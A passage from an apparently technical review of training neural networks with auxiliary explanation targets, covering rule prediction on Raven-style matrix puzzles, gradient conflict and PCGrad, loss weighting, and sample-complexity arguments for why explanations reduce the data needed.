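| Rule prediction only | 46.7 | 31.9 | 24.2 |
| Contrastive loss only | 35.3 | 20.7 | 19.0 |
| Both losses, without wrongly completed matrices | 58.0 | 37.2 | 26.5 |

A linear head on an SCL encoder trained only to predict rules reached 46.7% accuracy. The head can't be the main reason for the low accuracy, because the same kind of head reached 95.7% after training with both losses.

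A likely reason is that a solver can infer the rules from the top two rows, which are complete. Predicting them doesn't require working out what belongs in the missing panel or noticing that one candidate has the wrong shade of gray. The last row of the table supports this explanation. When Małkiński and Mańdziuk removed the wrongly completed matrices from the contrastive loss, SCL's accuracy fell from 95.7% to 58.0%, even though it still learned to predict the rules.

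A more powerful answer head might have extracted more from the frozen layers, so 46.7% is not a limit on what rule prediction can teach. Still, the result shows that a network can be trained on a complete and unambiguous account of the rules and lack much of what it needs to choose the panel. The explanation target is therefore useful alongside the answer loss but does not replace it.

### The dense code wins on PGM

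If ambiguity were the only problem, the sparse code should also do at least as well on PGM. It didn't. Małkiński and Mańdziuk trained SCL on all eight splits and got the following test accuracies, in percent:

| Split | Answers only | Dense code | Sparse code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 85.6 | 87.1 | 87.1 |
| Held-out attribute pairs | 40.8 | 79.6 | 63.6 |
| Held-out triple pairs | 64.5 | 76.6 | 64.0 |
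| Interpolation | 55.8 | 56.0 | 54.1 |
| Held-out triples | 27.0 | 23.0 | 30.8 |
| Held-out line type | 15.1 | 14.1 | 17.0 |
| Held-out shape color | 12.7 | 12.6 | 12.7 |
| Extrapolation | 17.3 | 19.8 | 17.5 |

The tie on the neutral split is expected, because most of those puzzles have one rule, and the codes are equivalent for a single rule. It is much stranger that the dense code beat the sparse code by 16.0 points on held-out attribute pairs and by 12.6 on held-out triple pairs. Every puzzle in those two splits has at least two rules, so these are the PGM puzzles on which the dense code is most often ambiguous.

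The dense code made SCL better at recombining familiar rules as well as at solving familiar puzzles. The sparse code also helped with recombining rules, but less. On attribute pairs, the share of above-chance validation accuracy that carried over to the test was 64% with answers only, 75% with the sparse code and 88% with the dense code.

On PGM, the dense code helped not only WReN and SCL but also MXGNet, a graph neural network that predates the sparse code. When MXGNet also predicted rules, its accuracy rose from 33.6% to 69.3% on attribute pairs and from 43.3% to 64.2% on triple pairs, according to *Deep Learning Methods for Abstract Visual Reasoning*. The same survey lists MXGNet among the networks that became less accurate on RAVEN or its variants when they predicted rules. Architecture alone therefore can't explain why rule prediction helps on some datasets and hurts on others.

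Rule labels lowered the extrapolation accuracy of WReN and two later networks, but they raised SCL's by 2.5 points with the dense code and by almost nothing with the sparse code. The PGM figures don't include the spread across runs, so small changes like these are hard to interpret, though rule labels evidently don't lower extrapolation accuracy in every network.

### Unambiguous codes and reusable parts

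One possible explanation is a trade-off between making the code unambiguous and reusing its parts, though the experiments did not test this directly.

In the dense code, the position for OR is 1 whenever a puzzle contains any of the six usable OR rules, such as OR on the size of shapes or the color of lines. A network can predict this position more easily if its shared layers represent OR in the same way in all six cases. The sparse code has a separate position for each of the six rules, so a network could learn a separate detector for each. Those detectors might depend on coincidences in the training puzzles, such as which other attributes had rules, and fail on a new combination.

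The sparse code can in principle express the new combinations. Even if no training puzzle has rules for both shape type and line color, [OR, shape, type] and [AND, line, color] still occur in separate puzzles, so the head is trained to output a 1 at each position. The difference would lie in what the shared layers learn during training.

On this account, the better code depends on the dataset. The dense code suits PGM because many puzzles have few enough rules for it to remain informative, and its reusable parts help with the held-out pairs. On I-RAVEN, the dense code loses nearly all its information and the ordinary test set doesn't require new combinations, so the sparse code works better.

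The results on held-out triples don't support this theory. Reusable parts should matter most there, because the sparse position for a held-out rule is 0 throughout training, while the dense positions for its relation, object and attribute are all 1 in some training puzzles. Yet accuracy fell from 27.0% to 23.0% with the dense code and rose to 30.8% with the sparse code, though these differences are small enough that another set of runs might reverse them.

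If the explanation loss is an average over positions, each position counts for 1/12 of it in PGM's dense code and 1/50 in the sparse code. With the same explanation-loss weight β, an error at one position then matters about four times less in the sparse code. This weaker signal could explain part of the sparse code's disadvantage on PGM, so a fair comparison would tune β separately for each code. Training a network on both codes at once would also help test the trade-off. If the trade-off is real, the combination should do well on both datasets.

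### Listing the parts and how they connect

A target can have reusable parts and still be unambiguous. *Training Neural Networks to Encode Symbols Enables Combinatorial Generalization* (Vankov and Bowers, 2019) introduces such a format for training ordinary networks. It has several slots that can each hold any symbol, followed by tables that record how the symbols connect.

The sentence "John loves Mary" can be encoded with Mary in slot 2, John in slot 3 and "loves" in slot 4. One table identifies who loves, with a 1 in row 4, column 3 to connect "loves" to John. A second table identifies who is loved, with a 1 in row 4, column 2 for Mary. "Mary loves John" has the same symbols in the same slots, but the two 1s swap columns. The dense code corresponds roughly to the slots without the tables. For the example matrix, a target with both slots and tables could list OR, AND, shape type and line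 color, and connect each relation to what it applies to.

The slots are interchangeable, and an extra random input determines which symbol goes in which slot. The network therefore has to learn to put any symbol in any slot, so that John means the same thing in slot 3 as in slot 1.

Vankov and Bowers tested the format on two small tasks. In the first, a recurrent network read three words with their roles, such as dog as subject, eat as verb and steak as patient, and then had to recall the word for one role. During training, one word never appeared in one particular role. When tested on that new pairing, the network recalled the right word an average of 30% of the time over 100 runs when trained on answers alone, and 74% when it also had to output the structured description. The researchers used the test set to decide when to stop training, which probably inflates both figures, but the network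 without the description did no better when it trained for longer.

In the second task, a convolutional network received an image of three colored shapes, one above the other. Two of them shared either a color or a shape, and the network had to give the position of the odd one out. Green objects appeared in training but were never the odd one out, whereas in the test the odd one out was always green.

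| Network | Accuracy with a green odd one out |
|---|---|
| Convolutional network, answers only | 29% |
| VGG-16, trained beforehand on photographs | 24% |
| With a structured target, connections left out | 34% |
| With the full structured target | 99% |

Three of the four networks got every training example right but did no better on the test examples than the 33% expected from guessing. The fourth solved almost every test example. Vankov and Bowers conclude that the improvement comes from the connections between symbols, not just from the extra output.

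The result is striking, but it is weaker evidence about explanations than it looks, because the network was learning a second way to express its answer more than a reason for it. The full target is a statement such as "the middle object is different from the top and bottom ones," which contains the answer but doesn't mention the color or shape that makes the object different.

The version without connections is also an odd control, because it only lists "top," "middle" and "bottom" in slots that the random input determines, so the network can produce it perfectly without looking at the picture. This rules out the possibility that just any extra output would help, which the 2018 WReN experiment left open for matrices. But it doesn't show whether a target that described the objects in detail but not their relations would also work.

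The improvement from 29% to 99% on a familiar color in an unfamiliar role shows a kind of generalization that neither the dense nor the sparse code has achieved on PGM's held-out triples. But these tasks are much smaller than PGM. The first has 5,400 possible training sequences, and the second has 18,000 training images. The format would be worth trying on matrices, where the target could include the rules without revealing the answer.

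### Thirteen networks with the sparse code

*A-I-RAVEN and I-RAVEN-Mesh* shows how far networks trained with the sparse code still are from applying rules generally. The A-I-RAVEN benchmark has ten splits based on I-RAVEN. In the simplest splits, one attribute always follows the constant relation in training and one of the other three relations in the test. Those three relations appear in training only on other attributes.

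The researchers trained each of 13 networks three times with sparse rule prediction at β = 1. The best test accuracy was 77.5% when they held out rules on position, 70.0% for color, 65.6% for size and 49.5% for type. When they held out color and type together, the best accuracy was SCL's 32.0%, although SCL solved 96.4% of validation puzzles, in which color and type stayed constant.

On this last split, the explanation loss with the sparse code trains the head never to predict the rules that the test requires. In the layouts with two parts, 12 of the code's 40 positions stand for progression, arithmetic or distribute three on color or type, and all 12 are 0 in every training puzzle. A dense code would have a 1 for progression whenever another attribute, such as size, follows a progression. But results on PGM give little reason to expect a large improvement from this, since SCL with the dense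 code scored only 14.1% when rules on line type were held out.

The researchers trained all 13 networks with the explanation loss and none without it, so the results can't show whether predicting the rules made the networks better or worse at the new splits. The results do measure how hard those splits are.

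## What the second loss does to the shared layers

The explanation loss changes the shared layers a little at every training step. Simple arithmetic shows when one of these changes improves the network's answers, but explaining why thousands of them together make a network better or worse is harder.

### One training step

The gradient of a loss is a vector with one number per parameter, which gives how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. Training moves the parameters against the gradient. Each head follows only its own loss, but the shared parameters θ follow the sum of two gradients:

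θ_new = θ − η(g_answer + β·g_explanation)

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. If the step is small, this update changes the answer loss by approximately

ΔL_answer ≈ −η(|g_answer|² + β·g_answer·g_explanation)

The first term is the progress the shared layers would make if trained on answers alone. The second term contains the dot product of the two gradients, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. If the gradients point in broadly the same direction, the dot product is positive and training on the explanation speeds up learning of the answer.

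Suppose a network has only two shared parameters and g_answer = (1, 0). Training on answers alone lowers the answer loss by η per step. If g_explanation = (0.5, 0.5), the dot product is 0.5 and the answer loss falls by η(1 + 0.5β), which is 1.5η at β = 1. If g_explanation = (−0.5, 1), the dot product is −0.5 and the answer loss falls by η(1 − 0.5β). It then stays the same at β = 2 and rises at larger β. At β = 10, the weight that Barrett and colleagues used, it would rise by 4η.

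This analysis covers one small step, not the end of training. Even a step in a helpful direction can do harm if it is too long. Suppose the answer loss is θ₁²/2, the first parameter θ₁ is 1, and η is 0.5. A step on answers alone moves θ₁ to 0.5 and cuts the loss from 0.5 to 0.125. Adding the helpful gradient (0.5, 0.5) at β = 10 moves θ₁ to −2 and raises the loss to 2.

The explanation loss also changes the second parameter, which does not affect the answer loss now but may affect it later. Du, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity*, argue that most of the benefit of an auxiliary task comes from such changes. If the two gradients were perfectly aligned, the extra loss would only raise the learning rate. They also point out that a step that worsens the main task can lead to better features later, so a negative dot product does not prove that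 the auxiliary task is harmful.

The second loss can also change where training ends. In an example from Du and colleagues, the main loss is (θ − 10)² and the auxiliary loss is θ². Starting from θ = −20, both losses push θ upward at first, but their sum is smallest at θ = 5, where the main loss is still 25. With a weight of 0.1 on the auxiliary loss, the minimum moves to about 9.1, where the main loss is 0.8. Some compromise remains because no value of θ minimizes both losses. A network large enough to answer every training puzzle and also name its rules can minimize both, at least on the training set.

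### Four possible sources of a gain

Training on answers alone may give the shared layers almost no useful gradient at first. For example, if a network must tell whether two shapes are the same, and every shape is equally common in "same" and "different" pictures, detecting one shape doesn't help it predict the answer until it can also detect the other and compare them. A target that names the shapes trains each detector directly. Researchers could isolate this cause by measuring accuracy on the training task itself, using a constant supply of new pictures so that the network can't memorize them. The network should be stuck near chance with answers alone, and a short period of training with explanations should be enough to start it improving, even if the researchers then remove them.

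Another possibility is that the shared layers already contain the necessary information, but in a form that the answer head can't easily use. To test this, researchers can freeze the shared layers of two networks, one trained with explanations and one without, and train new answer heads on each. If the network trained with explanations does much better with a linear head but not with a larger one, the explanations mainly made the features easier to use. Małkiński and Mańdziuk tried only linear heads on their frozen layers.

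The training answers may also fit several features equally well, and the explanation may determine which one the network learns. Vankov and Bowers's task with the green odd one out is probably an example. To test this, researchers could build training puzzles in which two features always give the same answer, and test puzzles in which they give different answers. They would train some networks with explanations that name one feature and the rest with explanations that name the other. If the networks' test answers follow the feature named in training, the content of the explanation made the difference. More training puzzles of the same kind would not have this effect, because both features would still fit all of them.

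Finally, the second loss may just act as regularization, meaning it discourages the network from fitting chance patterns in its training data. Standard regularization methods include keeping parameters small and stopping training early. If regularization accounts for the whole advantage, scrambled explanations should help about as much as real ones, and the advantage should disappear once the answers-only network has well-tuned regularization of its own.

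Milanesio, Ingrosso and Osella (2026), in *An Analytical Theory of Auxiliary Learning*, analyze a related benefit that comes from noise in the labels. A network with two outputs learns from examples labeled by a second, fixed network of the same shape, with random noise added to each label. Both tasks have the same ideal shared layers, so the auxiliary task does not change the best solution. It only affects how much the parameters fluctuate around it. For a linear network with a small learning rate, the error on the main task is

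ε_main = ε_0·(1 − ρ²·β(1 − β)/(1 + β))

where ε_0 is the error without the auxiliary task and ρ is the correlation between the two tasks' output weights. The best weight is β = √2 − 1, or about 0.41, however strongly the tasks correlate. The error then falls by 17% if ρ = 1 and by 4% if ρ = 0.5. The auxiliary task adds a second noisy measurement, which helps to average out the noise, but it also raises the effective learning rate, which makes the fluctuations larger. The two effects cancel at β = 1, and a larger weight does harm.

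This is unlikely to be why rule labels helped on PGM, because ε_0 in the theory is proportional to the variance of the label noise, and a puzzle generator's labels have no noise. Milanesio and colleagues also found that, from certain starting points, some nonlinear networks got stuck when trained on the main task alone but came close to the best solution when trained with an auxiliary task. This finding is closer to the missing-gradient explanation, though their analysis of it is preliminary.

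### Three shapes, same or different

Gülçehre and Bengio (2016), in *Knowledge Matters*, designed a task to show that some problems are hard to learn without intermediate targets. Each image has 64 by 64 black or white pixels and contains three Pentominoes, shapes made of five squares. The network has to tell whether all three are the same shape. Each of the ten possible shapes can appear in four rotations and two sizes, so two copies of the same shape may share few pixels. Guessing gives an error of 50%.

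To make the task easier, each shape sits inside one of 64 square blocks. The network has two parts. The first applies the same small network to every block and outputs 11 numbers per block, and the second computes the answer from these numbers. The intermediate target, or hint, gives each block one of 11 labels, either the shape it contains or "empty". The table gives test error in percent for three sizes of training set.

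| Method | 20,000 images | 40,000 images | 80,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine (not a neural network) | 50.2 | 50.2 | 49.6 |
| Convolutional network | 49.8 | 49.8 | 49.8 |
| Two-part network, answers only | 48.6 | 36.0 | 12.4 |
| Two-part network with hints | 30.7 | 3.1 | 0.01 |

The hints clearly made a large difference, but the experiment did not quite use the two-head design. Gülçehre and Bengio trained the first part of the network on the hints alone, then trained the second part on the first part's outputs. The answer therefore depended entirely on the predicted shapes, as in a bottleneck.

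In another experiment, both parts were trained together on λ·L_hints + (1 − λ)·L_answer, with λ lowered from 1 to 0.1 over the first 10,000 updates. In the β notation, the final weight on the hints is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. The training loss fell faster with hints than without them. The network without hints also overfitted, meaning it improved on its training images while getting worse on new ones.

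A third experiment best supports the missing-gradient explanation. The researchers gave the network hints for only one pass through 40,000 images, after which it still got 39% of test images wrong. They then trained it on answers alone, and by the 18th pass it made no errors on the training or test images. The same network did not generalize as well when trained from random parameters without hints. One pass with hints was therefore enough for later training on answers alone to reach a good solution.

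But a missing gradient can't be the only problem. The two-part network without hints classified all 20,000 training images correctly, so it had enough gradient to memorize them, but its test error was 48.6%. When the researchers trained a similar network on more than a million new images, where memorizing didn't help, its test error was still 27.5%. Gülçehre and Bengio conclude that hints both make optimization easier and act as regularization.

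They also tested how much the form of the information matters by replacing the pixels with symbols. In one version, each block had separate bits for shape, rotation and size, and an ordinary network learned the task perfectly. In another, each block had a single code with 80 positions, one for every combination of the three. This code contains the same information, but the same type of network got 22.5% of new examples wrong despite making no errors in training. A network with a different kind of unit, called maxout, solved both versions. Features that separate shape from rotation can therefore make an answer much easier to learn, but how much they help depends on the rest of the network.

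### Solving the task without hints

Networks can learn this task without hints. In the original version of their paper, Gülçehre and Bengio (2013) reported that every method without intermediate targets did no better than chance. But by 2016 they had trained a larger two-part network on answers alone, with a test error of 6.7%.

Ramapuram and Webb (2018), in *A New Benchmark and Progress Toward Improved Weakly Supervised Learning*, then solved the task with a generic network that had no built-in division into blocks and 98.5% fewer parameters than the larger two-part network. They used four techniques that had become common, including batch normalization, which rescales the values inside a network during training, and the Adam optimizer, which adapts the step size for each parameter. The network reached 100% accuracy with 486,000 training images and 99% with the 80,000 images from the earlier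 work. Even a reproduction of the older network made progress when they trained it for more than 1,000 passes.

The hints had mostly made up for weak training methods. They still helped somewhat, since the network with hints had an error of only 3.1% after 40,000 images. But the size of the gain depended heavily on how well the researchers had trained the network without hints, as it probably did for SCL on I-RAVEN.

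Changing the architecture can also provide some of the benefit of a second target. Ramapuram and Webb made a harder task in which the network has to tell whether the eight symbols in an image can be sorted into matching pairs. The pairwise module from Santoro and colleagues averaged 86.7%, and a 34-layer ResNet averaged 78.8%. A network that adds up the evidence for each type of symbol across the whole image scored 100% in all ten runs, with no intermediate labels.

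### Negative transfer and the weight β

The 39-point drop that rule prediction caused in one network's RAVEN score is an extreme case of negative transfer. *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025) lists three common causes: tasks that need different features, tasks with very different amounts of data, and gradients that point in conflicting directions. Generated puzzles all come with both an answer and an explanation, so the two tasks have equal amounts of data, but an explanation loss with a large weight can still dominate training much as a task with far more data would.

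The simplest remedy is to lower β. *Expectation Error Bounds for Transfer Learning in Linear Regression* (2026) derives the exact conditions under which auxiliary tasks help in linear models. In some cases any positive weight helps, and in others the tasks help only if their total weight stays below a limit.

The amount of tuning β needs varies a lot. *Dynin-Robotics* (2026) describes a robot controller with three auxiliary tasks, including predicting the goal state. The controller succeeded in 49.6% of familiar tasks when all losses had equal weight. Halving the auxiliary weights made almost no difference (49.4%), but doubling them cut success to 38.1%. By contrast, *Mitigating Representation Gaps in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Auxiliary Supervision* (2026) reports that, in networks that estimate the parameters of statistical models, an auxiliary loss worked about equally well over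 a sixteenfold range of weights.

The weights in that range are normalized so that 1 means the two losses contribute equally when training begins. Normalizing makes experiments easier to compare, because the raw value of β depends on how the researchers scaled their losses. On this scale, WReN's β = 10 is a weight of at least 3.3.

Researchers can also change β during training. In *Contrastive Learning through Auxiliary Branch for Video Object Detection* (2025), the auxiliary weight starts at w and falls in a straight line to zero at step k:

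β(t) = w·max(0, 1 − t/k)

The auxiliary task can then shape the features early in training, while the last part of training uses only the main loss. In the example with θ, training would first move θ toward the compromise at 5 and then toward 10, the best value for the main task. This schedule would not suit someone who also wants accurate explanations from the finished network, because the shared layers could lose information that only the explanation head needs.

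### Removing the conflict from the gradients

Du and colleagues adjust the weight automatically. At every step they compute the cosine between the two gradients, which has the same sign as their dot product, and leave out the auxiliary gradient if the cosine is negative. They prove that training then converges to a local minimum of the main loss if the steps are small enough, but the proof does not guarantee faster convergence.

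Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, keep both gradients but remove the parts that conflict. If the dot product is negative, their method, PCGrad, replaces the explanation gradient with

g_explanation − (g_explanation·g_answer / |g_answer|²)·g_answer

which is at right angles to the answer gradient. It changes the answer gradient in the same way and adds the two results. The table applies these methods to the conflicting gradients (1, 0) and (−0.5, 1), with β = 1. It also includes a version that adjusts only the explanation gradient.

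| Method | Combined gradient | Change in answer loss | Change in explanation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (0.5, 1) | −0.5η | −0.75η |
| Drop the explanation gradient | (1, 0) | −η | +0.5η |
| Adjust both gradients (PCGrad) | (0.8, 1.4) | −0.8η | −η |
| Adjust only the explanation gradient | (1, 1) | −η | −0.5η |

PCGrad beats the plain sum on both losses here, but its step is 1.44 times as long, so a higher learning rate would have given most of the same advantage on the answer loss. PCGrad also gives the two tasks equal priority, so it gives up some progress on the answer to help the explanation. For an auxiliary task, the version in the last row makes more sense.

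Experiments by Du and colleagues show that their method mostly limits the damage an auxiliary task does to the main task. They trained a network to recognize handwritten digits, with rotated digits as the auxiliary task. At a rotation of 135 degrees, the error was 2.11% without the auxiliary task, 2.50% with it, and 2.37% with both the auxiliary task and their method. At 45 degrees, their method had a slightly lower error than training on the main task alone (2.10% against 2.15%), but the difference is smaller than the variation between runs.

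The method did much better in a game where an agent collects rewards on a grid and can also learn by imitating a teacher. The teacher had trained on a version of the game with additional rewards, so its advice was only partly useful. After 10,000 steps, the agent averaged about 3 points with the method, compared with about 1 point if it ignored the teacher or always combined imitation with learning from rewards. When the teacher was perfect, however, simply adding the two losses worked better, because noisy gradients sometimes led the method to reject good advice.

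Yu and colleagues argue that conflict does damage when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss curves sharply, so that a step overshoots, but that it is not harmful in itself. They report large gains from PCGrad, including more than 30 percentage points on a set of reinforcement learning tasks. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021), which proposes a rival method called CAGrad, criticizes PCGrad for having no clear objective at each step. It also notes that PCGrad works well only if it handles the tasks in random order, and takes this as a sign that removing the conflicting part may not always be right.

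### Comparisons with a fixed weight

Two papers challenged the whole family of methods. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (Xin, Ghorbani et al., 2022) found that the methods did no better than ordinary training on a weighted average of the losses, across a range of language and vision tasks. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma et al., 2022) found that even an unweighted sum, with standard regularization, matched or beat the specialized methods. It suggests that many of these methods work partly as regularizers themselves.

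In *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization*, Gama and Grassi (2025) tested these conclusions on harder problems. The table shows the average percentage change in performance from training a network on several tasks at once instead of training a separate network for each task. A negative number means that joint training reduced performance.

| Problem | Equal weights | Well-chosen fixed weights | Best specialized method |
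|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping digits, one to classify and one to redraw | −9.0 | −3.3 | −2.1 |
| Street scenes, three tasks | −5.3 | +0.1 | +0.6 |
| Eleven properties of molecules | −135.7 | −53.7 | −53.6 |

Equal weights did much worse on all three problems, but well-chosen fixed weights nearly matched the best specialized method. But Gama and Grassi got those fixed weights by first running specialized methods and recording the weights the methods reached. Finding good weights from scratch usually takes several training runs, as *AutoScale* (2025) points out. Training with fixed weights was also less stable on the molecules. On two of the three problems, even the best method did not eliminate negative transfer.

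In *Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding–Generation Trade-off?*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked whether conflict between gradients is worth reducing. They trained small transformers in 63 configurations to answer questions about colored grids and to generate such grids from descriptions. The average score on the two tasks was 0.814 with a plain sum, 0.820 with a version of PCGrad and 0.818 with CAGrad. The amount of conflict at step 200 of 900 barely predicted the final score (a correlation of −0.198, with a confidence interval that includes zero). In a separate experiment, the score stayed flat as they removed more of the conflict.

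Gama and Grassi did find that specialized methods beat equal weights by more on problems where the tasks' gradients were less similar. The two results are compatible, because gradient conflict may help identify problems where equal weights work badly but be a poor predictor of which training run on a given problem will turn out best.

None of these comparisons involves rule prediction, and most count every task equally, whereas only the answer matters when the explanation is an auxiliary task. Still, they give little reason to start with a complicated method. A puzzle network has one extra loss, so trying five values of β with three runs each takes 15 training runs, far fewer than a similar search over the weights of 11 molecular properties. A fair test of a more elaborate method would compare it with the best of those five values and with a well-tuned network trained on answers alone.

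## Why explanations can reduce the number of examples needed

Gülçehre and Bengio's network learned to compare three shapes from fewer images when it was given hints. Learning theory studies when such a reduction is possible and how large it can be. This matters most when people have to write the explanations, because they need to know how many ordinary examples one explained example can replace.

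### Sample complexity

The sample complexity of a task is the number of training examples a learning method needs to reach a chosen accuracy with a chosen reliability. The accuracy requirement allows the trained network to get a share ε of new examples wrong, and the reliability requirement allows a probability δ that an unlucky training set leads to a larger error.

The simplest case is a learner that knows the right function is one of N functions and picks any function that fits all its training examples. A function that is wrong on more than a share ε of all examples fits one random example with probability below 1 − ε. It fits m random examples with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are fewer than N such functions, so the chance that any of them fits the whole training set is at most N·e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives

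m = (log N + log(1/δ)) / ε

With 1,000 functions, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, about 990 examples are enough.

A neural network can compute infinitely many functions, so theorists replace log N with another measure of how rich the family of functions is. For yes-or-no answers, they use the VC dimension d, the size of the largest set of inputs that the functions can label in every possible way. The sample complexity is then proportional to (d + log(1/δ))/ε, a known result restated in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026).

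An explanation could lower the number of examples needed by making the function easier to learn, which reduces d, or by making each example rule out more wrong functions, which replaces ε with a larger value. The formulas assume that new examples come from the same source as the training examples, so they apply to PGM's neutral split but not to its held-out rules.

### Heads that share nothing

If the answer head and the explanation head share no layers, they are two separate networks trained on the same puzzles. The explanation loss then has zero gradient for every parameter that affects the answer, so the answer network learns no more from puzzles with explanations than from the same puzzles without them.

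*CoT Information* (Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty, 2025) describes the same situation without mentioning layers. If a family of functions contains every pairing of an explanation function with an answer function, knowing the right explanation function doesn't rule out any answer functions, so explanations don't reduce the number of examples needed.

Sharing layers doesn't remove this problem by itself. A large enough network can still pair almost any explanation from one head with almost any answer from the other. Every positive result therefore assumes some link between explanation and answer, either in the family of functions or in what training does to the network.

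### Reasoning modes chosen by the question

*Supervising the Transfer of Reasoning Patterns in VQA* (Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues, 2021) assumes such a link for visual question answering (VQA), where a network answers questions about images. The explanation is a program, the sequence of operations that leads to the answer.

Their first assumption is that the answer is a mixture of reasoning modes:

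y = Σ_r π_r(q)·g_r(v)

Here q and v are vectors for the question and the image, g_r is the function for mode r, and π_r is its weight. The weights depend only on the question. If the question is whether a boat is small or large, nearly all the weight should go to a mode that classifies size.

The second assumption is that questions with the same mode have similar vectors. A network can then compute π_r from the dot product of q with u_r, the center of the cluster for mode r. The analysis omits the softmax that would normally turn these dot products into weights between 0 and 1. Each g_r is a sum of terms of the form a(b·v)^p, where a and p are numbers and b is a vector.

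Earlier work on two-layer networks gives an upper bound on the number of examples that gradient descent needs to learn a sum of such terms. Kervadec and colleagues extend it to the full mixture. Without program supervision, the network has to learn all the modes and the choice between them at once, and each term adds an amount proportional to

p·|a|·‖u_r‖·‖b‖^p

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. If the network can learn each mode by itself, the same term adds only

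p·|a|·‖b‖^p

The bounds otherwise have the same form, and both grow as 1/ε². The difference is the factor ‖u_r‖. Kervadec and colleagues assume that the entries of u_r follow a standard normal distribution, which they justify by the common use of batch normalization. For a vector with n entries, the expected length is then

C = √2·Γ((n + 1)/2) / Γ(n/2)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. C grows roughly as the square root of n. It is about 23 for question vectors with 512 entries and about 28 for 768, the sizes that large VQA networks of the time used. The paper puts the factor at around 20.

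The argument depends on the third assumption, that program supervision lets a network learn each mode separately, which the mathematics doesn't show. Kervadec and colleagues reason that predicting the program forces the network to represent the mode internally, and that later layers can then switch off whatever the mode doesn't need. This is plausible, but it assumes most of what a theorem should prove. A network could also compute the mode and pass it to the program output without using it to answer.

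The factor depends on how the question vectors are scaled, because C is the expected length of u_r. If the cluster centers had length 1, C would be 1 and the two bounds would match term by term.

The paper also compares upper bounds on the number of examples each method needs. If one method needs at most 20,000 examples and another at most 1,000, the first might still need fewer than the second. Kervadec and colleagues acknowledge that comparing bounds is inconclusive, but they consider these two comparable because both come from the same algebra. They also think the true difference is probably larger, because they simplified the choice of mode to a linear function.

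### Program prediction on GQA

Kervadec and colleagues tested the idea on GQA, a dataset of automatically generated questions about real photographs. Each question comes with a program made up of operations and their arguments. For "Does the boat to the left of the flag look small or large?", the operations are to select an object, find a related one and choose a size, and the arguments include the boat and the flag.

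Their network is a transformer with 26 million parameters. It processes the question and the image separately, then combines them in later layers. A program decoder starts from the same vector as the answer head. Its recurrent network turns this vector into a sequence of up to nine operations, chosen from 212. Other small modules then predict each operation's arguments, which can be words in the question, objects in the image (visual arguments) or the results of other operations.

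The decoder is a side output that adds four losses to the answer loss. The loss for visual arguments has a weight of 100, and the other three have a weight of 1.

The table shows percent accuracy after training with different parts of the program. The last column covers questions whose right answer is rare for that kind of question, so a network can't do well on them by guessing the usual answer.

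| Training target besides the answer | All questions | Rare answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.2 | 46.9 |
| Programs from other questions | 61.4 | 45.7 |
| Operation names | 62.5 | 46.5 |
| Operation names and how they connect | 62.8 | 46.8 |
| Everything except visual arguments | 63.7 | 47.3 |
| The full program | 66.2 | 49.9 |

Training with each question's full program raised accuracy on GQA by 4.0 points, while training with programs taken from other questions lowered it by 0.8. The gain on GQA therefore depended on the content of the explanations, not just on having a second loss. The 2018 experiment with matrices had no control with mismatched explanations.

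The breakdown fits the theory less well. Operation names identify the reasoning mode more directly than any other part of the program, yet they added only 0.3 points. That is within typical variation between runs, since the paper reports standard deviations of 0.1 to 0.4 for other GQA results. Visual arguments account for 2.5 of the 4.0 points. They identify the objects that matter for the question, so they probably helped the network connect words with the right parts of the picture more than they helped it separate its modes of reasoning. Their much larger weight may also have contributed.

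In an experiment that supports the same conclusion, Kervadec and colleagues first trained the network on perfect descriptions of the images, then switched to the output of an ordinary object detector. After this preparation, programs raised accuracy by only 1.0 point, from 66.4% to 67.4%, so the benefits of programs and clean visual input seem to overlap.

The decoder's position also mattered. The 67.4% came from a decoder placed after the layers that combine vision and language. With the decoder before those layers, accuracy was 66.5%, practically the same as without programs. An early decoder sends no gradient into those layers, where the network has to relate the words to the objects.

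These results support program prediction as a training method, but they don't show whether it reduces the number of examples needed, because the ablation used the same training questions throughout. A direct test would train models with and without programs on several amounts of data and compare how many questions each needs to reach the same accuracy.

### How many wrong functions an explanation rules out

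In *CoT Information*, "CoT" stands for chain of thought, the intermediate steps that a language model writes before its answer. But the paper's definition covers any function that maps an input to an answer and an explanation, in any order. The theory does not require reasoning modes or a particular kind of network.

Consider a wrong function whose answers differ from the right ones on more than a share ε of inputs. Training on answers alone exposes it only when an example falls in that share. Training with explanations also exposes it whenever its explanation is wrong, even if its answer happens to be right. Altabaa and colleagues measure this advantage by

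I(ε) = min over such functions h of −log P(h gives the right answer and the right explanation)

where P is the probability for a random input. The minimum picks out the wrong function that is hardest to detect. By definition, such a function fits one explained example with probability at most e^(−I), and m examples with probability at most e^(−mI). The rest of the argument is the same as before, and the number of examples that suffices becomes

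m = (log N + log(1/δ)) / I(ε)

The number of examples needed therefore scales as d/I instead of d/ε, where d is again the size of the family. Suppose d = 100, ε = 0.01 and I = 0.5. Ignoring constants, training on answers alone requires 100/0.01 = 10,000 examples, while training on answers with explanations requires 100/0.5 = 200, a fiftieth as many.

A value of 0.5 is easy to reach in principle. Suppose OR appears in 40% of the matrices and a solver always mistakes it for XOR. The two rules give the same missing panel unless the other two panels in its row have a value in common. If the generator made such overlaps rare, the solver might choose the wrong panel in only 1% of matrices. But if it names XOR as the rule, its explanation is wrong in 40% of matrices. The solver then fits a random explained example with probability 0.6, and −log 0.6 is about 0.51.

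A solver that names OR but still applies XOR always gives the right explanation, so only the 1% of its answers that are wrong can reveal its error. The calculation for this solver gives −log 0.99, or about 0.01, so a family that contains it again requires roughly 10,000 examples. I(ε) depends on the worst function in the family, so adding functions can lower it but never raise it. The large saving is guaranteed only if the family excludes functions that explain a puzzle with one rule and solve it with another.

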